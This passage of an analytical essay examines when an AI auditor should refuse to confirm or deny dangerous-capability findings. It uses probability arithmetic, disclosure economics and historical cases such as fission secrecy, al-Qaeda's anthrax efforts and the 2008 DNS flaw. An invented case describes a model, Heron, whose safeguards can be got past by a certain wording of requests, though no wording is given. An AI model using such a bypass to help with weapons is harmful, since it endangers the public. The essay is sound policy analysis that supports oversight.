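In the bottom row, the refusal leaves the reader's estimate unchanged at 10%. Mathematically, consistent use means that a refusal is equally likely with or without a finding, and only then does it carry no information. Because this auditor hides every finding, it must also refuse in every clean case. Jersey's regulator in effect advises public authorities to do the same.

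An auditor might settle for less. Suppose it wants to keep the chance of a finding, given a refusal, at or below some limit t. Rearranging the formula gives the smallest share of clean cases it has to refuse:

q ≥ p(1 − t) / (t(1 − p))

For a limit of 20%, this is 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.444, which means refusing 40 of the 90 clean models. The first refusals lower the chance the most. Refusing 10 clean models lowers it from 100% to 50%, refusing another 30 lowers it to 20%, and refusing the remaining 50 lowers it only to 10%.

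Hiding rare findings requires refusing to answer about far fewer clean models. If 1 model in 100 has a finding, the auditor can meet the 20% limit by refusing to answer about that model and 4 of the 99 clean ones. If 30 in 100 have findings, no policy can meet the limit, because even if the auditor refuses to answer about every model, the chance that a refused model has a finding is 30%. A reader may also have their own reasons to suspect Tern, perhaps because the same developer's previous model was dangerous. Under consistent use, a reader who starts at 50% will still be at 50% after a refusal, so the refusal hides what the auditor knows without reassuring the reader.

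The formula also assumes that readers know how often the auditor refuses in clean cases. If an auditor always refuses but readers believe that it clears clean models, they will take every refusal for a finding, including the 90 for clean models. For consistent refusal to work, an auditor therefore has to announce the policy and stick to it in public, because a single clearance shows readers that it makes exceptions.

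### Asking more than once

An auditor that refuses in half of its clean cases needs a way to choose which ones, such as tossing a coin. This works only if it tosses once for each model. Suppose several reporters ask about Tern, a month apart, and the auditor tosses a new coin each time. Every reporter gets a refusal if there is a finding, but if there is none, each has an even chance of getting a clearance, and a single clearance shows that there is no finding.

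Of the 90 clean models, about 45 would get a refusal the first time, 22.5 on average would get two in a row, and 11.25 would get three. All 10 models with findings would get a refusal every time. After two refusals, the chance of a finding is therefore 10 in 32.5, or 30.8%. It rises to 47.1% after three refusals and 99.1% after ten.

With n separate draws, q in the formula becomes qⁿ. Repeated refusals still raise the chance of a finding when q is high, but more slowly. If the auditor refuses in 90% of clean cases and draws afresh each time, ten refusals in a row raise it to 24.2%, above the 20% limit.

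The remedy is to draw once, record the result and give everyone who asks the same reply. The second reporter then learns no more than the first did, and the chance stays at 18.2%.

New versions of a model make this harder. Suppose the developer releases Tern 2 and Tern 3, and the auditor examines each. If a dangerous ability usually carries over from one version to the next, making a new draw for each version reveals the secret almost as quickly as making one for each reporter. The auditor could instead keep the original draw, so that a model line it has cleared stays cleared for as long as it is clean. But then a refusal for Tern 2 after Tern was cleared would prove that there is a finding, since a clean Tern 2 would have been cleared too. Only an auditor that always refuses avoids both problems.

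### Why clean developers break the silence

A developer whose model came out clean would like its customers, investors and regulators to know, and it can announce the result itself if the auditor won't. The formula should therefore use the share of clean cases in which neither the auditor nor the developer announces the result. Suppose the auditor refuses to clear 55 models, of which 45 are clean and 10 have findings. The chance that any one of them has a finding is 18.2%. If the developers of 30 clean models publish their results, 15 clean models remain with the 10 that have findings, and the chance for a model in that group rises to 40%.

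Economists call the full version of this process unraveling. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains it with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may not lie but may be vague or say nothing. If the seller says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, since a seller with even three apples could have said "at least three" and charged more. If the seller promises at least six apples, the buyer expects exactly six. The seller gains nothing by being vague, and so gives the true number.

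Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result for a salesman whose buyers expect anything he withholds to be unfavourable to the product. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018), the firm with the best news discloses it first, so an audience no longer thinks that a silent firm might be the best. The firm with the second-best news then gains by disclosing too, and so on down the ranking.

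Suppose an auditor grades AI models as giving no help with biological weapons, slight help or material help. Developers whose models give no help announce their grade. Readers then infer that a silent developer's model gives slight or material help, so developers with a "slight" grade announce theirs to avoid suspicion of something worse. Only developers whose models give material help stay silent, and readers can infer their grade from that silence.

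The result holds even without competition. Grossman's seller is a monopolist who will never see the buyer again, and a seller in that position should find it easiest to mislead. But the result does require several conditions, and an AI audit may not meet them all.

Unraveling requires that buyers can check what the seller tells them, as they can count apples. An auditor that refuses to confirm anything makes checking harder. If Tern's developer announces a clean result and the auditor will not confirm it, readers have to consider whether a developer with a bad result might make the same announcement. This slows unraveling but probably doesn't stop it, because a developer that has a copy of the audit report can show it to a large customer or a journalist, and laws against fraud make a false announcement risky.

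A developer that can't show the report can still signal a clean result by offering something like a warranty. Grossman also considered sellers of goods whose quality is too hard to describe or check, such as well-built cars. These sellers can offer a warranty, and buyers will suspect any seller who offers less than full cover. The developer might similarly promise customers generous compensation if its model turns out to have helped an attacker. A developer that knew of a dangerous finding would be more reluctant to make that promise.

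The seller must also know which news the audience wants to hear. Everyone prefers more apples, but according to CLS Blue Sky Blog, a seller who is unsure of the audience's preferences may find it safest to keep quiet. An AI developer could be in this position if its model has exceptional skill in biology, which may appeal to a drug company and alarm a regulator. Uncertainty about the audience is a less plausible reason for silence when a developer finds that its model gives material help with a weapon, because hardly any customer would welcome that.

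Real audiences may be less suspicious than Grossman's buyers. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study of how companies and investors behave when outside news might affect a company's share price. The study suggests that managers sometimes withhold good news and sometimes disclose bad news, and that investors do not always assume the worst about silence. Readers of AI audits will often be in a similar position to those investors. If another laboratory announces that its model can help with a biological attack, readers have to guess whether this is relevant to Tern before they can interpret the silence about Tern.

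These exceptions weaken the inference from silence, but an auditor cannot count on them. To hide the 10 findings reliably, the auditor has to keep the other 90 developers quiet too, probably by contract. Other auditors would have to impose the same terms, or developers who expect a clean result would take their models to an auditor that lets them publish it. The contract would also be hard to sell, because 90 developers would have to give up a commercial advantage to protect secrets about other developers' models.

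### When readers don't know whether there was an audit

In Grossman's example, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing what the company will earn. If the manager may have no forecast, investors can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no forecast, so silence is much weaker evidence of bad news.

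In the same way, a developer can hide a finding if readers do not know whether anyone audited its model, even when every developer with a clean result announces it. Suppose auditors examine 50 of 100 models and make findings about 10% of those 50, or 5 models. The developers of the other 45 audited models announce their clean results. Of the 55 models whose developers stay silent, 50 had no audit and 5 have findings, so the chance that a silent developer has a finding is 5 in 55, or 9.1%.

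This cover weakens as audits become more common. If auditors examine 90 of the 100 models, 9 have findings and 10 have had no audit, so 9 of the 19 silent models (47.4%) have findings. If auditors examine all 100, every silent model has a finding and unraveling is complete. An auditor that publishes a client list has the same effect on the models listed, and so does a law that makes audits compulsory.

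A silent developer's model is also more likely to be dangerous than to have been found dangerous. If the 50 models without an audit are just as likely to be dangerous as the others, about 5 of them have a dangerous ability that nobody has looked for. Adding the 5 known cases gives 10 dangerous models among the 55 silent ones, or 18.2%. A cautious customer should care about this figure, because the 9.1% covers only the dangers that auditors have found.

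When results come in degrees, unraveling begins but stops partway. Suppose auditors have scored half of all models for safety, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Readers might at first assume that a model with no published score would get 50, the average for unaudited models. Developers with scores below 50 would then say nothing. That lowers the average among models without published scores to 41.7, so developers who scored between 41.7 and 50 would do better to publish. Once they do, the average settles at about 41.4. Developers with scores above that publish them, and those with lower scores stay silent, so readers can't tell their models from untested ones.

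An auditor that wants to keep its findings secret therefore gives up less by hiding its client list than by refusing to clear any clean model. But hiding the list doesn't suit an auditor whose involvement is already public, and developers often have reasons to advertise an outside audit before they know the result.

### Side signals

An auditor can word its refusal perfectly and still give the secret away through something else that it or the developer does. A side signal is an action, delay, omission or piece of advice that reveals what a refusal was meant to hide. Official advice can be one, as it was when the NSA urged a faster change of encryption in December 2026. An AI audit can produce several kinds:

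| What outsiders notice | How a finding could cause it | An innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | The developer needs time to add protections | Bugs, or a shortage of computing power |
| New safeguards | The model has to refuse questions it used to answer | A change of policy for all models |
| Restricted access | Only vetted customers may use the dangerous ability | High running costs |
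| A change in the report's length | The auditor has removed a chapter, or added tests | A new template |
| An edit to a safety policy | The developer is preparing for a risk it now knows about | Routine tidying |

Each of these side signals can have innocent causes, so it changes the probability of a finding without establishing whether there was one. The size of the change depends on how much more common the signal is after a finding than in a clean case. Suppose the auditor refuses every time, 10 of every 100 models have findings, and developers delay release in 60% of cases with a finding and 20% of clean cases. Then 6 models with findings and 18 clean ones come out late. If Tern is late, the chance of a finding is 6 in 24, or 25%, even though the refusal itself provided no information. An on-time release is also evidence, because it lowers the chance to 4 in 76, or 5.3%.

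Several weak signals can together be strong evidence. Suppose developers also restrict access in half of the cases with a finding and a tenth of the cases without one, whether or not the release was late. If Tern is both late and restricted, the chance of a finding is 62.5%. In reality, the two signals would often share a cause, such as a developer's general caution, and the second would then raise the chance by less.

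Outsiders already watch for some of these signs. After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI developers published safety frameworks, which describe how they manage catastrophic risks from their most capable models. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to those frameworks, points to the AI Policy Watchtower, a tracker run by the nonprofit Midas Project. The tracker logs edits to AI companies' policy documents, including unannounced ones. Outsiders may therefore notice if a developer quietly rewrites its rules on biological risk a week after an audit.

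But an unannounced edit is fairly weak evidence of a secret. *Silent Revision* also considers the possibility that people who write a list of changes include the ones they intended and leave out any they didn't notice. Such oversights would leave uneven gaps in the record without any tendency to hide a particular kind of change. A reader would need to know how often companies make silent edits in ordinary weeks before drawing a conclusion from a silent edit that follows an audit.

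The auditor and developer have to be as consistent in their actions as in their words to suppress side signals. An auditor can easily use the same template and length for every model's report. A developer can wait for a fixed period before each release, whatever the audit found, although this delays 90 clean models to avoid revealing the other 10. Safeguards are the hardest to disguise, because anyone can ask Tern the biology questions that an earlier version answered. The developer could apply the same safeguards to all its models, but students and researchers who use the harmless ones would lose useful answers. Or it could leave Tern's safeguards unchanged to protect the secret, which would defeat much of the purpose of the audit.

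### The missing fission papers

Physicists discovered this problem during the Second World War, when they stopped publishing on nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. If each split atom releases enough neutrons to split others, the result is a chain reaction and possibly a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, had worried about such a chain reaction for years before German chemists announced the discovery of fission.

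Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes an early example of someone drawing a conclusion from secrecy. In about late January 1939, a telegram from Paris arrived at Columbia University for a visiting physicist, and a secretary opened it by mistake. Szilard later recalled that it said the French physicist Frédéric Joliot's experiments were secret. Szilard had little doubt about which experiment could be so important, and concluded that Joliot was working on fission. He was right about Joliot, but perhaps only by luck. Joliot had not begun his fission experiments when the visitor left Paris, and it is unclear what the telegram was about.

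Szilard then tried to persuade physicists in America, Britain, France and Denmark to hold back their results. The French refused because they doubted that everyone would keep to a pact, and feared losing credit and research money to those who published. In April 1939 they published an estimate of the number of neutrons released by each split atom, and the scheme collapsed.

A second attempt succeeded in June 1940, as German troops were overrunning France. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, wrote to the editors of scientific journals and asked them to send papers on fission to his committee before printing them. The committee published the harmless ones and circulated the rest privately. According to Weart, it had complete control of American fission research within a few weeks, with no government involvement.

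The organisers also recognised that physicists lost something by staying silent. Szilard had suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up a publication before they had made their names. Breit expected to print the withheld papers eventually with their original dates, so that the physicists would get the credit. An auditor that asks clean developers to keep quiet might have to offer them something comparable.

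The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov had helped to discover in 1940 that uranium atoms sometimes split without any neutron striking them, and by 1942 he was a lieutenant in the air force. Scientific Russia's anniversary profile, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, recounts that he came across some recent foreign journals and saw that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a nuclear weapon and that their research was now secret. He wrote to Stalin to urge that Soviet research resume.

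Flyorov's inference was a good one. The war had taken many physicists away from their usual research, which could explain a general decline in papers. But fission had been one of the most exciting subjects in physics in 1939, and American physicists would have had little reason to stop writing about it if it had turned out to be a dead end. In the formula, q was low, so silence was strong evidence of something to hide. Flyorov could infer from it that there was an effort, but not whether the effort was succeeding.

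A steady supply of harmless papers might have disguised the gap. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) states that all publications on atomic topics disappeared from the end of 1940, which is probably an exaggeration, since Breit's committee did let some through. But there were evidently too few to make research look normal.

Flyorov's influence is less certain. The Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* reports that he first wrote to Igor Kurchatov, his former supervisor, enclosing pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb. When Kurchatov did not reply, Flyorov wrote to Stalin, but it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw that letter. On 28 September 1942 the Soviet leadership did order the Academy of Sciences to resume uranium research and report by the following April on whether a bomb was possible.

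In Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway traces that order to another source. In October 1941, a Soviet spy had sent Moscow a secret British report, which concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible within a few years. Moscow did nothing with it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who oversaw Soviet intelligence, suspected a trap. The order came only after Stalin received separate information about German work on a bomb. Flyorov had correctly guessed from public journals what his government already had in a stolen document but did not yet believe.

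The censorship was much better at protecting the content of the research. In 1940 Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and found that it absorbs very few, which made it suitable for a nuclear reactor. Fermi thought it absurd to keep the figure secret, but a senior colleague persuaded him to do so. German scientists later got the measurement wrong, gave up on carbon, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they could never get enough of. Weart thinks publishing the correct figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

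## When the bare existence of a hazard is worth hiding

In the example of 100 audited models, hiding 10 findings perfectly costs the other 90 models their clearance. That price is worth paying only if hiding the existence of a finding prevents harm that hiding its content would not. The argument for paying it has four premises:

1. Adversaries do not already assume that the hazard exists.
2. Learning that it exists would change what they attempt, or narrow their search.
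3. Defenders can protect themselves without knowing that it exists.
4. The auditor and the developer can keep side signals from giving the refusal away.

Refusing to confirm or deny a hazard is worthwhile only if all four conditions hold. The refusal protects nobody if adversaries already assume the hazard exists, or would do nothing new on learning of it. If defenders need to know about the hazard, the refusal harms the people it is meant to protect. And if side signals reveal the hazard anyway, the secrecy burdens everyone without hiding anything.

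### What adversaries already assume

Official confirmation that a hazard exists would tell a large intelligence service little, because it already plans on the basis that ciphers have weaknesses and that AI models can help to write malware. It can also investigate many suspicions at once. Smaller groups have to choose which suspicions to pursue and may never get to a hazard they only vaguely believe in, so confirmation could help them more.

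The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this problem in *Information Hazards* (2011), which describes several ways true information can create risk. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, can be a data hazard. A general idea, such as using fission to make a bomb, can be an idea hazard even without the details. An attention hazard arises when someone increases a risk just by drawing attention to a potent idea or fact, even one that is already public. Bostrom reasons that there are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary faces "a vast search task" in finding the best one. When defenders publicly concentrate on their worst vulnerability, they do part of that search for the adversary.

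A message from inside al-Qaeda seems to describe an attention hazard from the adversary's side. In late 2001 Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter, bought two used computers in Kabul for $1,100. According to ArtsJournal (2004), which quotes Cullison's account, someone had stolen them from al-Qaeda's central office the night before the city fell. One, used mainly by Osama bin Laden's deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, held nearly a thousand documents.

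On 15 April 1999, al-Zawahiri wrote to Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief, about a book he had been reading on biological weapons. *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* (Pita and Gunaratna, 2009) prints a long extract from the message. Al-Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed such weapons only because "the enemy drew our attention to them". In his account, the enemy kept worrying aloud that they were simple to make from materials that were easy to get. He may have had chemical weapons in mind too, since his list of further reading included a book called *Chemical Warfare*, but he went on to discuss germ attacks.

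Al-Zawahiri did not say whose warnings he meant. Pita and Gunaratna suggest he meant those of William Cohen, the US defense secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said the same amount of anthrax spores, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. But George Tenet, a former CIA director, traced al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway. The organisation that al-Qaeda set up in the early 1990s also had a committee for such weapons. Harmouch (2026), in The Washington Quarterly, describes the group's work on these weapons as the result of a longstanding ambition, which bin Laden called a religious duty.

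Bin Laden made that statement in 1998, after Cohen's broadcast, so it does not contradict al-Zawahiri. But the committee makes it hard to believe that Western warnings first gave the group the idea of mass killing. More probably, al-Qaeda already wanted such a weapon and the warnings drew its attention to germs. That reading rests on one sentence by one man, but it fits Bostrom's definition well, because the warnings would have narrowed a search already under way.

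### What adversaries do once they know

Al-Zawahiri and Atif started al-Qaeda's chemical and biological weapons programme the next month, on a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Their first recruit, a Pakistani microbiologist, could not obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor had only a bachelor's degree, and had to abandon the laboratory when the US-led coalition attacked Afghanistan in October 2001. Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and equipment, but managed only to spray a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993.

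The warnings therefore seem to have changed what al-Qaeda attempted but not what it achieved. They may even have misled it, since the weapon was much harder to make than the public warnings implied. Counting on that happening again would be reckless. The programme failed because it lacked expertise, and an auditor who finds that an AI model can assist with biological weapons worries that the model could provide that expertise.

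Learning that a hazard exists can also help an adversary who isn't told where to look. Suppose the adversary can think of 100 possible attacks, at most one of which works, and needs a month to test each. If it sees only a 10% chance that any of them works, 100 months of testing has a 10% chance of success. After 50 failures, the chance has fallen to 5.3%, and the adversary may well give up. Suppose instead that someone confirms that one of the 100 works. The search still takes about 50 months on average, but it is certain to succeed, so the adversary has good reason to continue. If the announcement also reveals the type of attack, leaving only five candidates, the average search falls to three months.

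#### The flaw that Dan Kaminsky announced

In 2008, computer-security researchers unintentionally tested this in public. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Early that year, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky accidentally found an unusually effective way to plant false addresses in DNS servers. A criminal could use it to send people who typed their bank's name to a fake site.

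Kaminsky reported the flaw to the companies that made the software and kept quiet in public. According to ADTmag's *Massive Patch Coming for DNS Vulnerability* (2008), 16 researchers met at Microsoft in March to plan a response. On 8 July the companies released a fix together. Kaminsky announced that there was a serious flaw but said he would withhold the details for a month.

*Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* (2008), an advisory from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, named the type of attack, listed three known weaknesses that contributed to it, and described the fix. It also reported that researchers had combined these weaknesses into "extremely effective exploitation techniques", but did not explain how.

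In *An Astonishing Collaboration*, a post from his blog that CircleID reprinted, Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate in public for about thirty days. The next day, Bellovin (2008) pointed out on a mailing list for network operators that the DNS engineer Paul Vixie had described the basic idea at a conference in 1995.

On 21 July, thirteen days after the announcement, a researcher using the name Halvar Flake published a guess at the method. In *DNS Speculation*, Flake (2008) wrote that he had done almost no work on network protocols, had spent a few minutes every other evening reading a beginner's text on DNS, and thought his answer was almost certainly wrong. It was close but incomplete, according to natron (2008) in *Kaminsky's DNS Issue Leaked?*, a mailing-list post from the same day. Matasano, a security firm that already knew the details, then posted a confirmation that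 filled in the rest. eWeek reports that the firm removed the post and apologised, but copies survived. CircleID's *Day 30* dates the first published attack code to 23 July and the first reports of possible attacks to 28 July.

The secret lasted from at least March until July while outsiders didn't know there was anything to find, even though researchers at many companies knew it. Once outsiders learned that the hazard existed, the method stayed secret for less than two weeks. The underlying idea had been in print for thirteen years by then. This is good evidence that news of a hazard can shorten the search for it, but it doesn't isolate the effect of learning only that the hazard exists, because the announcement also gave the type of attack and the fix, and an insider confirmed the answer.

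The security writer Bruce Schneier doubted that silence would have achieved much. In *The DNS Vulnerability*, he argued that Kaminsky was probably not the first to find the flaw and certainly would not have been the last, and he later added a note that someone else had found it first. He was also sure that criminals had the details before the public leak. But the first reports of possible attacks came only after other people had published working attack code, which suggests that the flaw was not widely exploited before then. Secrecy can therefore be useful even when a few adversaries already know about a hazard.

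### What defenders need to know

The companies' fix worked whether or not anyone understood the flaw. A DNS server accepts a reply only if it carries the right identifying number, and the fix gave forgers more to guess. Jackson (2008), in *DNS May Be Patched, but Danger Still Lurks*, reports that it cut the chance of a correct guess from one in 65,000 to as little as one in 2 billion. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein had built the same protection into his own DNS software in 2000. Schneier points out that Bernstein had foreseen this general type of attack, though he had not discovered Kaminsky's.

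Defenders needed to know that they were in danger, though they did not need the method. Thousands of organisations had to interrupt their work to install the fix, and each needed a reason. Vixie, who coordinated the companies' response, thought the warning was reason enough. *Paul Vixie Responds To DNS Hole Skeptics* (syncro) quotes him telling operators that their "DNS house is on fire" and that they should take the hose. Richard Bejtlich (2008), who advised managers on security, replied to Flake on a mailing list that he could not simply tell executives to "trust Dan", because they had to weigh costs against benefits.

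Many organisations were slow to install the fix even after a public warning. By early August, 70% of Fortune 500 companies had installed it on their mail servers, 15% had run into technical trouble and 15% had not started. Without the warning, presumably even fewer would have installed it. Schneier noted that operators who had put off installing the fix rushed to do so once the details leaked.

The premise that defenders don't need to know the hazard exists is therefore strongest when one company can remove the hazard by itself, because the auditor can tell that company privately, and weakest when protection depends on many people each deciding to act. People may also need to know for other reasons, such as holding the developer to account.

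Flake also objected that, even when defenders have all the fixes they need, they can't learn how quickly others could work out the flaw if nobody speculates in public. Suppose an average person with some security knowledge would take N days. Flake reckoned that a clever criminal with money at stake would need a quarter of that, so defenders have a month of safety only if N is at least 120 days. Defenders who don't know N may believe they have a month when they have a day. Flake's own guess took thirteen days, so by his ratio a criminal would have needed about three. Kaminsky later said that people had begun to work out the first details within two days.

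An auditor could answer this by privately measuring N. It could give a few skilled testers the same public information that outsiders have and time how long they take to find the hazard. That would set a realistic limit on how long to keep the secret. But every tester who succeeds is one more person who might leak it, as Matasano did.

### Acting on a secret without revealing it

Others can see when people protect themselves against a hazard, so the premise about defenders is in tension with the premise about side signals. Kaminsky told his audience in August that "all patches can be reverse engineered," meaning that anyone can work out what was wrong with software by comparing it before and after a fix.

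He had tried to prevent this by choosing a fix so broad that it didn't point to any one flaw. He called it a "sledgehammer" that made attacks harder "without necessarily saying why". He invited researchers to "assume I found nothing" and to treat the announcement as a stunt to get older bugs fixed. But he admitted it was still obvious that something new had been found. He might have hidden that too if the companies had released the fix at different times and cited only the older bugs, but then fewer people would have felt any urgency about installing it.

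A request for silence can also draw attention to a hazard. Bejtlich compared Kaminsky's request to Barbra Streisand's lawsuit over a photograph of her home, which drew attention to what she wanted to hide. Bostrom warns that an adversary who discovers an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, in his view a rather dull book, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Edge (2008), in *Details of the DNS flaw revealed*, blames the leak on the attempt to contain the information.

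Consistent use keeps the wording of a refusal from pointing anyone to biology or to Tern, but it doesn't prevent accidental leaks. In March 2026 Fortune (2026) found a draft blog post that the AI company Anthropic had left in a publicly searchable data store. In the draft, the company named an unannounced model, Claude Mythos, and wrote that it believed the model posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, so the leak revealed it less than two weeks early. An auditor that meant to hide a finding for years would have to protect every draft and email about it for just as long.

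### Discoveries and capabilities

Anyone who knew about Kaminsky's flaw could use it. The same is true of a mathematical weakness in a cipher, and of the encryption findings of December 2026. Others can repeat the reasoning without the discoverer's permission or equipment, and nobody can take the knowledge back. Confirming that such a weakness exists also tells capable mathematicians that it is worth looking for.

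A dangerous capability is different because it belongs to a particular model. If Tern can plan a cyber attack, someone who learns this gains nothing directly unless they can use Tern. How much an announcement helps an adversary therefore depends on who has access to the model.

With open weights, the developer publishes the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. The developer cannot recall those copies, monitor them or stop users from removing the safeguards. A capability in an open-weight model is therefore much like a discovery, because an adversary who hears that Tern can help with an attack can download it and start using it.

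If the public can use Tern only through the developer's own service, the developer can filter requests, close accounts and change the model quickly. An adversary who learns of the capability has more reason to try to use it, but still has to get past those defences. A developer that has released the model's weights cannot respond in these ways.

If the developer has not released Tern, hardly anyone outside can use it, and an announcement mainly informs rivals and thieves. Rivals learn that the capability is achievable. Bostrom cites the nuclear bomb as an example of how merely showing that something is possible can make others more likely to succeed in replicating it. But a rival would still need a lot of computing power and skill to train a comparable model, and may be close to doing so anyway. When Anthropic announced Mythos, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026)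 reported that OpenAI was already finishing a similar model.

A thief who copies an unreleased model's weights has everything that an open-weight release would have given them, and defenders may not know that the model has been stolen. A thief who steals only a login can use the model until the developer notices. Even closely held models face this risk. SingerLewak's *Anthropic's Mythos Preview* (2026) notes reports that someone gained unauthorised access to the restricted model through an outside vendor. Thieves learn which model to steal when someone announces that it has a rare capability, although they are probably watching the leading laboratories already.

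Capabilities can also produce discoveries. Mythos Preview can find unknown flaws in other people's software, and anyone who learned of those flaws could exploit them without the model. Anthropic announced the capability and published test results, but kept many of the individual flaws confidential while the software's owners repaired them.

### Six levels of existence

So far "the hazard exists" has stood for a single fact. An auditor actually has several facts to hide or reveal, and can refuse to confirm or deny each one separately. In this table the auditor reveals one more fact in each row:

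| Level | What the auditor might reveal | What an adversary gains | What a defender gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | "We examined a model in May" | Almost nothing | Knowledge that someone is checking |
| Finding | "We found a dangerous capability" | A reason to start looking | A reason for general caution |
| Domain | "It concerns biology" | A much shorter search | Knowledge of which agencies and companies should prepare |
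| Severity | "It would be material help to a novice" | An idea of whether the effort will pay | An idea of how much to spend |
| Model | "The model is Tern" | A target to use or steal | Knowledge of which product to restrict |
| Mechanism | "These requests draw the help out" | The help itself, if they have access | What the developer needs for a repair |

The mechanism is part of the finding's content, and hardly anyone would publish it before a repair. The other five concern the hazard's existence. In 2008 Kaminsky and the companies revealed all five and hid only the mechanism.

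An auditor could also reveal the levels in a different order, publishing the domain and the severity but hiding the model: "One of the eight models we tested this year gives a novice material help with biological weapons." Health agencies would learn nearly everything they need to prepare. An adversary would have eight candidates, each equally likely (12.5%) if nothing else set them apart. This protection is modest, since the adversary could try all eight, and side signals could soon single out Tern. Hiding the name also leaves seven clean developers under suspicion. Still, the name is often the most useful fact to hide, because most defenders outside the developer can prepare without it, while an attacker cannot use the capability without finding the model.

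Hiding that an audit took place gives the most protection, for as long as neither the auditor nor the developer mentions it, but it also hides that an auditor is checking the developer.

### Three invented cases

#### Biological help from a public model

Suppose that anyone can use Tern through its developer's service, and an auditor finds that it gives material help with making a biological weapon.

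Adversaries probably already suspect that some AI model could do this, but not that Tern can. Naming it would save them from testing dozens of models, and they could open an account the same day. They would still have to get materials and practical laboratory skill, obstacles that defeated al-Qaeda, so the news would probably increase attempts more than successes. The developer can add safeguards as soon as the auditor tells it privately. Health agencies and companies that make DNA to order can prepare after a warning that names only the domain.

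The premise about side signals holds only until the developer adds the safeguards, because any user can notice them. The auditor therefore has good reason to hide the finding until the safeguards work, which might take weeks. After that, hiding the finding achieves little, because an adversary who hears about the help can no longer easily get it.

If Tern's weights are open, the developer cannot repair the copies people have already downloaded, so there is no clear point at which the secrecy could end. Any other tester could also find the same hazard and publish it. The auditor could still hide Tern's name for a while and brief health agencies in confidence, but it should expect the secret to get out and use the time to prepare.

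#### A cyber capability in an unreleased model

Another developer has built a model called Petrel and not released it. An auditor finds that Petrel can break into well-defended company networks without human help.

The argument for hiding this is weak. Adversaries have good reason to expect such models, and cannot use Petrel unless they steal it. Defenders, meaning everyone who runs a network, need time to prepare before other developers catch up. Mythos Preview posed nearly the same choice, and both its developer and an outside evaluator published findings about it. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks was a main reason Anthropic restricted access to it. The UK's AI Security Institute reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks in *Our evaluation of Claude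 Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The Decoder, summarising that evaluation, noted that comparable models were probably not far behind and listed the basic defences the institute recommended, such as regular patching and strong access controls.

Petrel's auditor could do the same by publishing the capability and its severity but withholding any specific software flaws until the software's owners have fixed them. The best reason to hesitate is the risk of theft, so if the developer's security is poor, the auditor might give the developer a few weeks to improve it before publishing.

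#### A safeguard failure awaiting repair

A third model, Heron, is open to the public and has safeguards that should stop it from helping with weapons. An auditor finds a way to word requests that gets past them, and the developer has not yet fixed the flaw.

This is a discovery as much as a capability, since anyone with an account could use the wording. People already assume that safeguards sometimes fail, and some try to break Heron's every day. But they don't know that one method defeats all of Heron's safeguards, and learning this would give them the same reason to persist as the adversary with 100 possible attacks. Only the developer can repair the fault, so other defenders can do little with the news except stop relying on the safeguards. The developer can make the repair on its own computers, so unlike the DNS companies, it doesn't have to release a patch that the public can study,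 although persistent users may notice that Heron behaves differently.

All four premises hold reasonably well here until the repair is finished. However, the developer may delay the repair because nobody outside knows about the hazard. The DNS method became public in thirteen days, and a developer should not get six months of secrecy for something skilled outsiders could uncover in two weeks.

A fixed delay would solve much of this problem. The auditor could announce that it publishes every safeguard result 60 days after the test, whether or not it found a failure. Until then, it would refuse to confirm or deny anything about any model. The delay wouldn't reveal whether a model had failed, because the auditor would hold passing results just as long. Developers of models that passed would have their good publicity delayed by 60 days instead of losing it entirely.

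## The December 2026 warning about weaknesses in encryption

On 2 December 2026 the US government announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the encryption now in use. It did not name the encryption or describe the weaknesses, so this was an acknowledged withholding. Officials wanted to prompt defenders to act without helping anyone exploit the weaknesses.

The government's advice was mainly about public-key cryptography, which lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key. It also lets a computer check that a website or software update is genuine. Most public-key cryptography is either RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers, or elliptic-curve cryptography, which relies on a different mathematical problem and uses shorter keys. A large enough quantum computer would break both, so in 2024 the US standards agency, NIST,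 released replacements known as post-quantum cryptography. Nobody has built such a computer yet, and many organisations had planned to take years to switch.

### The rumours of late November

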